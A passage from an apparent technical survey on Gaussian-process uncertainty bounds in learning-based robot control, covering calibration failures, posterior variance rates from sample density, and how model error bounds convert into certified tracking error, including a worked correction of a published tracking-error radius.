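| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 35% |

The robot-arm figures probably overstate how often the bound fails. Capone and colleagues compared the band with noisy test measurements, so where the band is narrow, noise alone can cause a violation even though f lies inside it. The house-price figures still give reason for concern, since even the more cautious method failed on a third of the test points with 450 samples.

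They also simulated a one-link arm with a motor, trained the models on 10 samples, and set the gains for a tracking error of at most 1. The robust method stayed within this limit, but the standard fit and a fully Bayesian GP, which averages over the hyperparameters, did not.

Tests of norm-based bounds also support the advice to choose a length scale that is too short rather than too long. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, generated 50 functions and drew 10,000 data sets from each. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, the band contained the function every time. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, 6 of the 50 functions violated a 99% bound more often than the permitted 1%.

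If the length scale is too short, the norm limit B should be larger, although Fiedler and colleagues state that their bound holds without change. The same function can have a larger norm under a shorter length scale, by a factor of up to the square root of the ratio of the two length scales in each dimension (1.6 in their test). They also derive a bound that tolerates a wrong kernel. It contained every function in the swapped case, but its average width was about 96, while the ordinary band could be no wider than about 8.

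### Norm limits that nobody can check

Norm-based bounds don't assume that f is random, but they fail in much the same way if B is too small. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in algorithms that tune a controller by testing settings on the machine and must avoid dangerous ones. The best known, SafeOpt, tries a setting only if the lower edge of the error band shows it to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found that existing implementations replaced the proven multiplier of σ(x) with a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

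To see what the constant 2 does, they generated 100 functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each. The samples covered only the interval from 0 to 1, but the band had to hold from −2 to 2. It failed in 27% of cases on average, with large differences between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

| Multiplier of σ(x) | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
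| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, true norm | 0 |
| Proven formula, norm set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

At δ = 0.01, about 100 failures would have been acceptable. The proven formula was therefore safe with the right norm but not with a wrong one, and in practice an engineer can't tell which case applies. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound B. Choosing a huge B to be safe doesn't work either, because the band becomes so wide that the algorithm stops exploring. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat the criticism for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*.

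Some researchers try to estimate the norm instead. *PACSBO* (2024) does so from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Both still assume that f belongs to the kernel's function space.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to remove the GP from the safety argument. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance and the noise never exceeds E, then every measurement yᵢ gives

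|f(x) − yᵢ| ≤ E + L‖x − xᵢ‖

This holds with certainty for any kernel. The GP only decides where to look next, so a bad fit costs performance but not safety.

The same inequality could serve as the model error bound of a tracking controller. At the leftmost point of the running example's circle, with L = 1.03 and noise of at most 0.3, f lies within 2.4 of the nearest sample's measurement. The GP band is wider than this wherever σ(x) exceeds 0.25. An engineer still has to know L, but unlike the norm, a limit on steepness has a physical meaning. The method is of little use for the tanh function, because L = 400 allows f to change by up to 8 within a distance of 0.02 from a sample.

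### Recalibration and conformal prediction

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche also mention recalibrating the model after training. A simple way to do this is to hold back n measurements and compute the score sᵢ = |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)|/σ(xᵢ) for each. If the scores are larger than the GP predicts, the engineer widens the band to match.

Conformal prediction uses n held-back measurements to bound the model error. Each measurement's score is |y − μ(x)|/σ(x), its prediction error divided by the model's standard deviation. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If the next measurement comes from the same source as the held-back ones, so that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. Therefore |y − μ(x)| ≤ q σ(x) with probability at least 1 − α. This bound requires no assumption about the prior, the hyperparameters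 or the shape of the noise distribution. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 held-back measurements.

This guarantee covers one new measurement, averaged over the places where it might fall, but the Lyapunov argument needs a limit on f at all states at once. The guarantee also depends on the new states resembling the old ones. In the tanh test, measurements held back from the upper half would all have small scores, so q would be useless in the lower half. Weighting the scores can correct for a known shift in how often the machine visits each state, but not for states missing from the data.

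An engineer can instead treat each complete run as one item and record the largest score in it. Then 99 recorded runs are enough to give a bound that holds throughout the next run with 99% probability. The controller and the mix of reference paths have to stay the same, because raising the gain or retraining the model changes which states the machine visits. Adaptive versions widen the band after each miss. They control the long-run share of misses but don't prevent the first one, which could be a collision.

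### Noise in the measurements and the state

The independence of the noise matters because the GP treats each additional sample as new evidence. With n samples at nearly the same state, σ(x) is about σ_n/√n. If a badly calibrated sensor adds 0.1 to every acceleration reading, averaging doesn't remove the offset, and the band keeps shrinking around the wrong value as more samples are added. With σ_n = 0.1 and √β = 9.6, the band no longer contains f after about 92 samples.

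Norm-based bounds do not require fully independent noise. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) requires only that the noise be conditionally independent, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and notes that independently generated disturbances meet the first condition. A gust of wind that lasts for several samples does not meet it and requires a bound that allows correlated noise, such as that of Teutsch and colleagues.

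Noise in the measured state causes two further errors. During training, the engineer assigns each measurement to a slightly wrong state. During operation, the controller computes its prediction at the measured state x̃ instead of the true state x. If the two differ by at most ν, then

|f(x) − μ(x̃)| ≤ η(x̃) + L_f ν

provided that x̃ also lies in the region. In the running example, an error of 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the bound. For the tanh function it can add 4. The training error has the same size, L_f ν per sample, but it enters through the measurements and can bias the prediction in one direction where f curves. The feedback term also acts on the wrong state. With the example's feedback of −2e₁ − 3e₂, a speed error of 0.01 changes the input by 0.03. Lederer devotes a separate part of the 2023 thesis to learning from disturbed state measurements, with experiments on robotic manipulators.

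### Leaving the region and changing systems

The state must also stay in the region that the model error bound covers. Lederer and colleagues ensured this in 2021 by restricting the starting states. The Lyapunov function must be smaller at the start than anywhere on or beyond the region's edge, and it must decrease at every state in the region where it is not already below that level.

In the running example, the reference path comes within two units of the region's edge, so a tracking error of more than two units can take the state outside. Doubling both sides of the region raises √β only from 9.6 to 9.7. But σ(x) is large in the added part unless there are samples there, and its size is accurate only if the hyperparameters are right.

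The last assumption is that f stays the same after the engineer collects the data. Lederer gives examples where it doesn't, such as patients who change their behaviour over time and vehicles exposed to wind or water currents. The formula for σ(x) ignores the age of a sample, so an old measurement reduces the uncertainty as much as a new one. If a robot arm picks up a load that shifts f by 0.5, the calculation for the sensor offset applies again, and about four old samples at the same state are enough for the band to exclude the new f.

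If f changes slowly, a limit D on its rate of drift can be used to correct the band. When the oldest sample has age T, adding 2DT is enough as long as the absolute values of the measurement weights in the prediction sum to at most 1. If the sum is larger, the correction has to grow with it. An engineer can also make time an input to the kernel, so that old samples gradually lose their influence, but this adds another length scale that has to be set correctly.

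Updating the model during operation helps only if the controller also discards old data. When 50 samples from before the function changed are close to 50 from after, the model's prediction is about halfway between the old and new functions, and its uncertainty σ(x) is smaller than with either set alone.

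## How sample placement sets the uncertainty

If the prior is right, the data affect the model error bound almost entirely through σ(x). The exact variance formula contains the inverse of an N-by-N matrix, so it doesn't show how many samples a given accuracy requires or where they should be. A simpler upper bound on the variance uses only the number of samples near x and their distance from x.

### A bound from nearby samples

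Take a kernel that depends only on the distance between two states and decreases with it, as the squared exponential kernel does. Write k(ρ) for its value at distance ρ, so that k(0) = σ_f² is the variance without data. If m samples lie within a distance ρ of x, then

σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k²(ρ) / (k(0) + σ_n²/m)

The proof starts by dropping every sample farther than ρ from x. This never lowers the variance at x, because adding a sample to the GP reduces that variance by c²/(v + σ_n²), which is never negative. Here c is the current covariance between f(x) and the function value at the sample, and v is the current variance of the function value at the sample. The variance calculated from the m nearby samples is therefore an upper bound on the variance from all N.

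The last step is to find a lower bound on how much the m samples reduce the variance. The reduction is k(x)ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k(x), which is at least ‖k(x)‖² divided by the largest eigenvalue of K + σ_n²I (the most this matrix can stretch a vector). The largest eigenvalue of K is at most its largest row sum. Each row has m entries, none above k(0), so the largest eigenvalue of K + σ_n²I is at most m k(0) + σ_n². Each of the m kernel values in k(x) is at least k(ρ), so ‖k(x)‖² ≥ m k²(ρ). The reduction is therefore at least m k²(ρ)/(m k(0) + σ_n²), and dividing top and bottom by m gives the bound.

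Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, derive the bound this way. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (2016) uses the same calculation within a longer proof and identifies the worst case, in which all m samples lie at one point at the full distance ρ and the bound is exact.

With σ_f = l = 1 and σ_n² = 0.01 as before, the bound gives σ(x) ≤ 0.10 when 20 samples lie within 0.1 of x. If all 20 samples instead lie at a single point two length scales from x, σ(x) is 0.99. A million samples at that point would still leave σ(x) at 0.99, because σ_n²/m is already negligible with 20 samples and only the distance matters.

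In the running example, the rightmost point of the circle, (2, 0), is 0.125 from the nearest of the 81 grid samples. With these hyperparameters, that sample alone gives σ ≤ 0.16. The leftmost point, (−2, 0), is 2 from its nearest sample, which gives σ ≤ 0.99.

The value 0.16 is too high by a factor of at least two. Using only the two nearest samples in the exact formula gives σ = 0.08 at (2, 0), and the other 79 can only lower it. These two samples lie on opposite sides of the point, so the GP can interpolate between them. The bound also covers the case where both samples lie on the same spot and interpolation is impossible.

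Earlier bounds used only the one or two nearest samples. As Lederer and colleagues point out, these bounds work well for small data sets but stop improving as data accumulate. Even if the nearest sample lies exactly at x, one noisy measurement cannot reduce σ² much below σ_n². Allowing m to grow removes this limit.

### Choosing the radius

The bound holds for every radius, so an engineer can pick the one that gives the lowest value. A slightly looser form shows what is at stake:

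σ²(x) ≤ [k(0) − k²(ρ)/k(0)] + σ_n²/m

The bracket is a distance term, which grows with the ball's radius because samples farther from x constrain f(x) less. The other part is a noise term, which shrinks as the ball takes in more samples. The proof treats every sample in the ball as if it lay at the edge, so enlarging the ball to take in more samples also increases the distance term.

Lederer and colleagues test the bound at x = 1 with samples drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, σ_f = l = 1 and σ_n² = 0.1. With N = 100, about 200ρ samples lie within ρ of the test point, which gives:

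| Radius ρ | Samples m | Distance term | Noise term | Bound on σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 0.0009 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 0.065 | 13 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.221 | 0.001 | 0.47 |

Using all 100 samples gives a bound four times as large as using only the nearest 13. The increase comes from the bound, since the other 87 samples always improve the GP itself.

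### Decay rates in one dimension

As N grows, the best radius shrinks, because a smaller ball then still contains enough samples to average out the noise. For the squared exponential kernel the distance term is about ρ²/l² when ρ is small, so with σ_f = 1 the quantity to minimise is

ρ²/l² + σ_n²/(2Nρ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ³ = σ_n² l²/(4N), which is 0.063 for the case in the table. At this radius the sum equals 3ρ²/l². The radius falls as N^(−1/3), so the bound on σ² falls as N^(−2/3).

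The bound on σ² falls more slowly with N for the Matérn kernel with ν = ½, which is k(ρ) = σ_f² exp(−ρ/l). This kernel has a corner at zero distance, where the squared exponential kernel is flat, so correlation drops faster between nearby points. At a tenth of a length scale, the correlation is 0.905, compared with 0.995 for the squared exponential. The distance term is about 2ρ/l instead of ρ²/l², so the best radius and the bound on σ² both fall as N^(−1/2).

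Lederer and colleagues also try samples that thin out towards the test point, with density p(x) = 4|1 − x|. A ball of radius ρ then contains about 4Nρ² samples instead of 2Nρ, so the noise term rises much faster as the ball shrinks. The best radius is therefore larger, and so is the distance term.

To halve σ, σ² has to fall to a quarter. If σ² falls as N^(−a), that takes 4^(1/a) times as much data:

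| Kernel | Samples around x | Bound on σ² falls as | Data needed to halve σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | uniform | N^(−2/3) | 8 times |
| Matérn ½ | uniform | N^(−1/2) | 16 times |
| Squared exponential | density zero at x | N^(−1/2) | 16 times |
| Matérn ½ | density zero at x | N^(−1/3) | 64 times |

Thinning out the samples around x doubles the data needed to halve σ with the smooth kernel and quadruples it with the rough one. Each halving of σ takes 8 times the data in the best case and 64 times in the worst, so reducing σ to a quarter takes 64 times the data in the best case and 4,096 times in the worst.

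Lederer and colleagues compared the bounds with the exact variance, averaged over 20 data sets. For the Matérn kernel with many samples, the two differed only by a constant factor, so the bound's rate is that of the GP itself and a better proof could not improve it. However, draws from a Matérn ½ prior are too rough for the model error bound to apply, so in certified control this kernel is mainly useful for showing how much roughness increases uncertainty.

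For the squared exponential kernel, the factor of 8 overstates how much more data is needed to halve σ. The true multiple is just over 4 when there are many samples. No arrangement of N samples gives a smaller σ at x than placing them all at x, which gives σ² ≈ σ_n²/N, so with many samples halving σ takes at least about four times the data. Evenly spread samples come close to this limit when the kernel is very smooth, according to Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees*.

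The squared exponential kernel's guaranteed decay rate is slow, but it is enough to make the whole model error bound go to zero, because β grows only logarithmically with N and any positive power of N eventually grows faster.

### A measure of density that depends on the kernel

Counting samples in a ball requires choosing a radius and assumes that distance determines how informative a sample is, which fails for some kernels. In their 2023 paper on episodic learning, Lederer and colleagues define a data density, ρ(x), that avoids both problems. Because ρ also denotes the radius here, ρ(x), with its argument, always means the density.

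For a kernel that depends only on distance, call a sample x′ near x at level s if

k²(x, x′) ≥ k²(0) − 1/s

Raising s makes the criterion stricter, so fewer samples qualify. The density ρ(x) is the largest s at which at least s σ_n² k(0) samples still qualify. The density is high only if many samples are strongly correlated with x. Noisier measurements lower ρ(x) because the required number of samples rises with σ_n².

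The definition makes the two terms of the local bound easy to control. With the samples that qualify at level ρ(x), the distance term is at most 1/(ρ(x)k(0)), because that is what qualifying means. The noise term is also at most 1/(ρ(x)k(0)), because enough samples qualify. Adding them gives

σ(x) ≤ √( 2 / (ρ(x) k(x, x)) )

Quadrupling the density halves the guaranteed uncertainty. With 100 uniform samples, ρ(x) is about 159, and the radius set by the definition gives a bound of 0.112, about 3% above the 0.109 given by the best radius.

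The formula gives a looser bound where data are missing. At the leftmost point of the running example, with σ_f = l = 1, the density is about 1.02 and the formula gives σ ≤ 1.4. This exceeds 1, the value without any data, so an engineer should always use the smaller of the two.

Which samples count as near x depends on how the prior allows f to vary. With a squared exponential kernel, the near samples lie in a ball around x, or in an ellipsoid if each coordinate has its own length scale. For example, if a joint's friction varies slowly with speed, the length scale might be 4 for speed and 1 for angle. A sample that differs from x by 2 in speed is then as informative as one that differs by 0.5 in angle. With a periodic kernel, a sample one full turn of the joint away is as informative as one at x.

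Ordinary distance between x and a sample is the least reliable guide to uncertainty under the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′. This kernel describes functions f(x) = wᵀx, so a measurement in the same direction from the origin as x gives the slope in that direction, however far away it is. In one dimension, with σ_n² = 0.01, a single sample at x′ = 1 reduces σ(1) to 0.10, while one at x′ = 10 reduces it to 0.01 because the same noise causes a tenth as much error in the slope.

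The general definition of ρ(x) captures only part of this. It counts a sample x′ if k²(x, x) ≤ k²(x′, x′) ≤ 1/s + k²(x, x′), which for the linear kernel selects samples in roughly the same direction as x and slightly farther from the origin. The sample at x′ = 10 meets this condition only when s is very small. The resulting bound on σ(1) is about 140, which is valid but too loose to be useful, since the true value is 0.01.

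The 2021 tests show the same weakness in a related bound for general kernels. With a polynomial kernel and a neural network kernel, the bound on σ² fell as N^(−1/2), while the exact variance fell roughly as 1/N. With these kernels, data from the whole region affect the variance, but the bound uses only local samples and so leaves out most of the data.

### More state variables

In d dimensions, the number of uniformly drawn samples in a ball of radius ρ is proportional to Nρ^d. Halving the radius leaves half the samples in one dimension but only a sixteenth in four, so in higher dimensions the ball has to stay large and the distance term shrinks slowly. Lederer and colleagues use the density measure to derive a guarantee that σ falls as N^(−1/(2d+2)) for squared exponential and Matérn kernels.

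This guarantee is loose for smooth kernels. In one dimension it gives N^(−1/4), whereas the best radius gave N^(−1/3) for the squared exponential kernel. In the derivation, the ball shrinks in proportion to 1/s. Another result in the same paper shows that samples within a constant times 1/√s qualify for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν of at least 3/2. That ball is larger when s is large, and counting its samples gives N^(−1/(d+2)).

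*Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, 2026) uses the sharper exponent, obtaining the factor n^(−1/(d+2)) after n experiments with a Matérn 5/2 kernel. Its GP learns the expected payoff of control inputs in automated laboratories, not the dynamics, but it uses the same kind of step to get from sample density to uncertainty.

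Kim and colleagues go further and use the samples' fill distance h, the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest sample. Their bound on the largest σ² also has a gap term and a noise term, but both depend on the kernel's smoothness. For N evenly spread samples in d dimensions and a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, the bound implies that σ falls as N^(−ν/(2ν+d)). Setting ν = ½ gives N^(−1/(2d+2)), so the 2023 guarantee has the right rate for the roughest kernel but too slow a rate for the others. As ν grows, the rate approaches N^(−1/2) in any dimension.

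The rates translate into these multiples of data for halving σ:

| State variables d | N^(−1/(2d+2)) | N^(−1/(d+2)) | Close to N^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | about 4 |
| 2 (one joint) | 64 | 16 | about 4 |
| 4 (two-joint arm) | 1,024 | 64 | about 4 |
| 12 (six-joint arm) | 67 million | 16,384 | about 4 |

Dimension still matters with a smooth kernel, even though the last column makes it look irrelevant, because the rate applies only once the samples fill the region closely enough. In a region ten length scales wide in every direction, a grid with one sample per length scale needs about 100 samples for a single joint, 10,000 for a two-joint arm and 10¹² for a six-joint arm. Bloor and colleagues likewise find that the number of experiments needed before their bound applies grows at least exponentially with d.

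*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that, without sensor noise, how fast the variance at x falls depends on the smoothness of the kernel and on how quickly the samples close in on x. For kernels of finite smoothness, *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) concludes that the number of points needed for a given variance still grows exponentially with the dimension.

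A controller doesn't need a good model of the whole region. Lederer and colleagues note that dense samples along a line through x are enough for σ(x) to go to zero. An arm that repeats one path collects such samples. The number of samples within ρ of a state on the path is then proportional to Nρ in any dimension, so the bound on σ falls at the one-dimensional rate of N^(−1/3), even with twelve state variables.

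This holds only on the path. With σ_f = l = 1, σ is 0.29 at a state 0.3 to the side of a straight line of samples and 0.47 at a state 0.5 to the side, even with unlimited data on the line. A joint with an imperfect model always runs slightly to the side of the path, so the certificate needs samples across a band around the path about as wide as the tracking error.

### The sparsest region visited

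The total number of samples is therefore a poor predictor of the certified error. A single error bound for the whole motion must hold at the worst state, so the region with the fewest samples dominates it, as Lederer and colleagues observe. The uniform bound of Bloor and colleagues has the same property because its constant grows with the inverse of the lowest sample density in the region. An engineer who certifies only the states near the path needs no data from states the machine never approaches.

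Suppose a one-dimensional state moves back and forth over an interval ten length scales long, and that 990 of 1,000 samples lie in the first nine tenths. The last tenth then has 10 samples per length scale, compared with 110 elsewhere. With σ_f = 1 and σ_n² = 0.1, the local bound gives σ ≤ 0.24 in the last tenth and σ ≤ 0.11 elsewhere, so the last tenth makes the guarantee for the whole motion more than twice as wide. Reducing 0.24 to 0.11 would take 100 more samples if they were all placed in the last tenth, but another 10,000 if sampling kept the old proportions.

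## From model error to tracking error

The mismatch f(x) − μ(x) can drive the joint off its path. To bound how far, an engineer first bounds the filtered error r and then converts that bound into limits on the position and velocity errors. The best-known published bound contains a mistake in the conversion.

### The filtered error

Under the control law of the first section, the filtered error r = λe₁ + e₂ obeys

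ṙ = f(x) − μ(x) − k_c r

For V = r²/2 this gives

V̇ = rṙ = r(f(x) − μ(x)) − k_c r² ≤ |r| (η(x) − k_c|r|)

The inequality uses the model error bound |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x). When |r| > η(x)/k_c, the bracket is negative, so |r| falls.

If η is constant, or if the engineer uses its largest value, the equation for r also gives the speed of convergence:

|r(t)| ≤ |r(0)| e^(−k_c t) + (η/k_c)(1 − e^(−k_c t))

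The effect of the starting error fades, leaving a limit of η/k_c. With k_c = 2, η = 1 and a starting value of r = 3, the limit is 0.5, and r falls below 0.55 after about 2 seconds. However, r may never reach 0.5 exactly. Umlauft and Hirche (2019) make the same point about their own bound in *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning*. An engineer who wants a guarantee after a finite time therefore certifies a value slightly larger than the limit.

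For Umlauft and Hirche's norm-based bound, the failure probability δ is the fraction of possible noisy data sets for which the guarantee fails. They describe it as a fraction of machines, but that suits the Bayesian bound, where f is random. Neither the machine nor the controller is random, as they stress, so δ is not a fraction of runs. If the model error bound holds for a given machine and data set, the tracking guarantee holds on every run, and if it fails, every run uses the same faulty model.

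### Position and velocity

Since e₂ is the rate of change of e₁, the definition of r can be rewritten as

ė₁ = r − λe₁

This has the same form as the equation for r, with r in place of the mismatch and λ in place of k_c. If |r| ends below η/k_c, then |e₁| ends below that value divided by λ. The velocity error is e₂ = r − λe₁, and each of its two parts is at most η/k_c. Hence

|e₁| ≤ η/(k_cλ) and |e₂| ≤ 2η/k_c

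The certified error set consists of all errors with |e₁| ≤ η/(k_cλ) and |r| ≤ η/k_c. It is a parallelogram in the plane of e₁ and e₂. An error inside it cannot leave, because |r| does not increase on two of the edges and |e₁| does not increase on the other two.

The position limit cannot be lowered, because a constant mismatch of size η produces an error equal to the limit. The joint then behaves like a spring under a steady load. The feedback multiplies the position error e₁ by the stiffness k_cλ, and the joint settles where k_cλe₁ equals the load.

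The velocity limit is looser. In the running example, with k_c = 2 and λ = 1, the limit is η, but the velocity error cannot exceed η/2, even if the mismatch switches between +η and −η at the worst moments. The limit is nearly exact only when k_c is much larger than λ.

Raising λ can also tighten the velocity-error bound, even though λ does not appear in 2η/k_c. Swapping k_c and λ leaves the feedback −k_cλe₁ − (k_c + λ)e₂ unchanged, so the same proof also gives |e₂| ≤ 2η/λ. The engineer can use the smaller of the two bounds.

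If σ_f = l = 1, the running example has η ≈ 1.05 at a state where σ = 0.1. If η were this small everywhere, the certified errors on a circle of radius 2 would be 0.53 in position and 1.05 in velocity.

### A radius that is too small

In Theorem 4.1 of their 2019 paper, Lederer and colleagues state that, with probability 1 − δ, the tracking error converges to the set

‖e‖ ≤ η(x) / (k_c √(λ² + 1))

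where ‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂²). A short calculation shows that this radius is too small. Let the joint hold a fixed position, and let the mismatch at the state where it comes to rest be d. At rest e₂ = 0 and ṙ = 0, so r = d/k_c and

e₁ = d/(k_cλ)

With k_c = 2, λ = 1 and d = η = 1, the joint rests at e₁ = 0.5, because r is then 0.5 and ṙ = 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The theorem's radius is 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35. Whenever d = η, the resting error exceeds the radius by a factor of √(λ² + 1)/λ, which is √2 at λ = 1.

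The mistake comes from using V = r²/2 as a Lyapunov function for e, although it is zero along the line e₂ = −λe₁. The condition |r| ≤ η/k_c describes an infinite strip around that line, and the proof shows that V falls outside the strip. The radius in the theorem is the distance from the origin to the strip's edge, so the theorem's set is the largest disc that fits inside the strip. An error can therefore lie outside the disc but still inside the strip, where V need not fall.

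A simulation is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because √β is so large. In the running example √β ≈ 9.6, so at λ = 1 the resting error leaves the disc only if the mismatch exceeds 9.6/√2 = 6.8 standard deviations. At any state chosen in advance, the posterior gives this a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. For other values of λ, ignoring the small term γ:

| λ | Resting error at d = η, divided by published radius | Mismatch needed to leave the disc |
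|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.0σ |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.3σ |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.8σ |
| 3 | 1.05 | 9.1σ |

At λ = 0.1, an ordinary mismatch of one standard deviation is enough. Such a controller would be slow, taking about ten seconds for its position error to decay, but the theorem allows any positive λ. A tighter model error bound also makes the mistake more serious. If √β were 4.2, the rough estimate given earlier for a bound without the grid's slack, a mismatch of 3σ would be enough at λ = 1.

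The same radius appears on Lederer and colleagues' poster for the paper and in the theorem of Umlauft and Hirche, whose proof shows only that r reaches the interval of half-width η/k_c. *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control* (Lederer, Capone and colleagues, 2020) avoids the faulty conversion by bounding a weighted error that corresponds to |r|. This bound is correct, but it still describes the endless strip, so an engineer needs to derive a bound on e₁ from it before comparing it with a clearance.

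The 2019 paper's qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. The tracking error shrinks in proportion to η, so better data reduce it, and raising either k_c or λ can make it as small as desired for a fixed η.

### A Lyapunov function for the whole error

In their 2021 paper, Lederer and colleagues replace r²/2 with a function that is positive for every nonzero error. They also drop the term −λe₂ from the control law, so the simple equation for r no longer holds. The error now obeys

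ė₁ = e₂

ė₂ = −k_cλe₁ − k_ce₂ + f(x) − μ(x)

Without the mismatch this is a linear system ė = Ae, where A has the rows (0, 1) and (−k_cλ, −k_c). The Lyapunov function is

V = eᵀPe = p₁₁e₁² + 2p₁₂e₁e₂ + p₂₂e₂²

with P chosen so that AᵀP + PA = −I. This choice makes V fall at the rate ‖e‖² when the model is perfect. Written out, the matrix equation gives three conditions:

2k_cλp₁₂ = 1

2k_cp₂₂ = 1 + 2p₁₂

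p₁₁ = k_cp₁₂ + k_cλp₂₂

For k_c = 4 and λ = 2, the gains in the paper's synthetic test, p₁₂ = 0.0625, p₂₂ = 0.141 and p₁₁ = 1.375. With an imperfect model,

V̇ ≤ −‖e‖² + 2η(x) |p₁₂e₁ + p₂₂e₂|

so V might not fall in the region L where ‖e‖² ≤ 2η(x)|p₁₂e₁ + p₂₂e₂|. If η is constant, L consists of two discs that touch at the origin. Their centres are ±(0.0625η, 0.141η) and their radius is 0.154η.

L itself cannot serve as the certified set, because V may rise inside it and the error may drift out. But V falls everywhere outside L, so in the long run it cannot stay above the largest value it takes in L. The certified set is therefore the smallest level set of V that contains L. In this example the largest value of V in L is 0.0716η², and the level set eᵀPe ≤ 0.0716η² is an ellipse that reaches

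|e₁| ≤ 0.23η and |e₂| ≤ 0.72η

A constant mismatch of η leaves the joint at rest with a position error of e₁ = η/8 = 0.125η, well inside the ellipse. The certified bound on the position error is 1.8 times this value. A mismatch that switches sign at the worst moments can raise the position error to 0.136η and the velocity error to 0.34η.

The theorem is misworded. Lederer and colleagues call L the region where V decreases, and require every state outside L to lie in the set of permitted starting states. L is actually the region where V may fail to decrease, so L itself must lie in that set for their proof to hold.

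The quadratic function can also certify the original control law, with its −λe₂ term, so the methods can be compared on the running example (k_c = 2, λ = 1):

| Method | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2019 radius (not valid) | 0.35η | 0.35η |
| From r to e₁ and e₂ | 0.50η | 1.00η |
| V = eᵀPe with AᵀP + PA = −I | 0.75η | 1.68η |
| Largest possible with mismatch up to η | 0.50η | 0.50η |

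Both valid methods give conservative bounds, but the bound through r is tighter and doesn't require solving a matrix equation. The quadratic function, however, works for any stable linear feedback, including the 2021 control law.

Its weakness is the velocity error at high gain. With λ = 2 and the 2021 control law, the limits are:

| k_c | Largest possible position error | Certified position error | Largest possible velocity error | Certified velocity error |
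|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.136η | 0.230η | 0.34η | 0.72η |
| 16 | 0.031η | 0.052η | 0.10η | 0.33η |
| 64 | 0.008η | 0.013η | 0.03η | 0.16η |

Quadrupling the gain cuts the certified position error to about a quarter but only halves the certified velocity error, which shrinks like 1/√k_c. The velocity error shrinks more slowly because V gives little weight to velocity at high gain, where p₂₂ is close to 1/(2k_c) and p₁₁ hardly changes. L extends to position errors proportional to 1/k_c. An ellipse wide enough to contain them extends √(p₁₁/p₂₂) times as far in velocity, and this ratio grows like √k_c.

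By contrast, the machine's largest possible velocity error falls almost in proportion to 1/k_c once the gain is high. When k_c is at least 4λ, rewriting the 2021 feedback in the 2019 form with different constants avoids the loss. For k_c = 16 and λ = 2, the equivalent constants are 13.7 and 2.3. The bound through r then gives a velocity error of 0.15η instead of 0.33η, and the exact position limit of η/32.

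The certified ellipse also depends on the unit of time, because the matrix I adds a squared angle to a squared speed. For the controller with k_c = 4 and λ = 2, measuring time in half-seconds instead of seconds changes the certified position error from 0.23η to 0.22η and the certified velocity error from 0.72η to 0.81η, after conversion back to seconds. Both certificates are valid, so the engineer may use the smaller limit for each component. The bound through r limits position and velocity separately and does not depend on the units.

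### Uncertainty throughout the set

So far we have treated η as constant. In reality it varies, so the certificate must use its values at all states the joint could reach, including those off the path.

Suppose the joint has to hold one position and the engineer takes so many samples there that σ is practically zero. If η were evaluated only at the reference, the certified error would also be practically zero. But with σ_f = l = 1, σ is 0.47 at a position error of 0.5, so with √β = 9.6 the mismatch there could be as large as 4.5. In the running example, the feedback at that point supplies an acceleration of only k_cλe₁ = 1. The mismatch could therefore drive the joint to that point and keep it there without violating the model error bound.

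This makes the calculation circular: the size of the set depends on η, and the largest η depends on the size of the set. An engineer can resolve the circularity by starting with a large set and shrinking it:

1. Choose a size R and consider all errors with |r| ≤ R and |e₁| ≤ R/λ.
2. Find the largest η(x) at the states x_d + e, for all these errors and all points of the reference path. (Here x_d stands for the reference position and velocity together.)
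3. If this value is below k_cR, an error that starts in the set stays in it. Divide the value by k_c to get a smaller R, and repeat.

Each round is valid because the previous one has shown that the error ends up in the smaller set or arbitrarily close to it. Suppose k_c = 2 and λ = 1, and the largest η in the set with R = 1 is 1.5. The next set has R = 0.75. If the largest η in that set is 1.2, R falls to 0.6. The procedure stops when shrinking the set no longer lowers the largest η. If the first check fails, the engineer needs a higher gain or more data.

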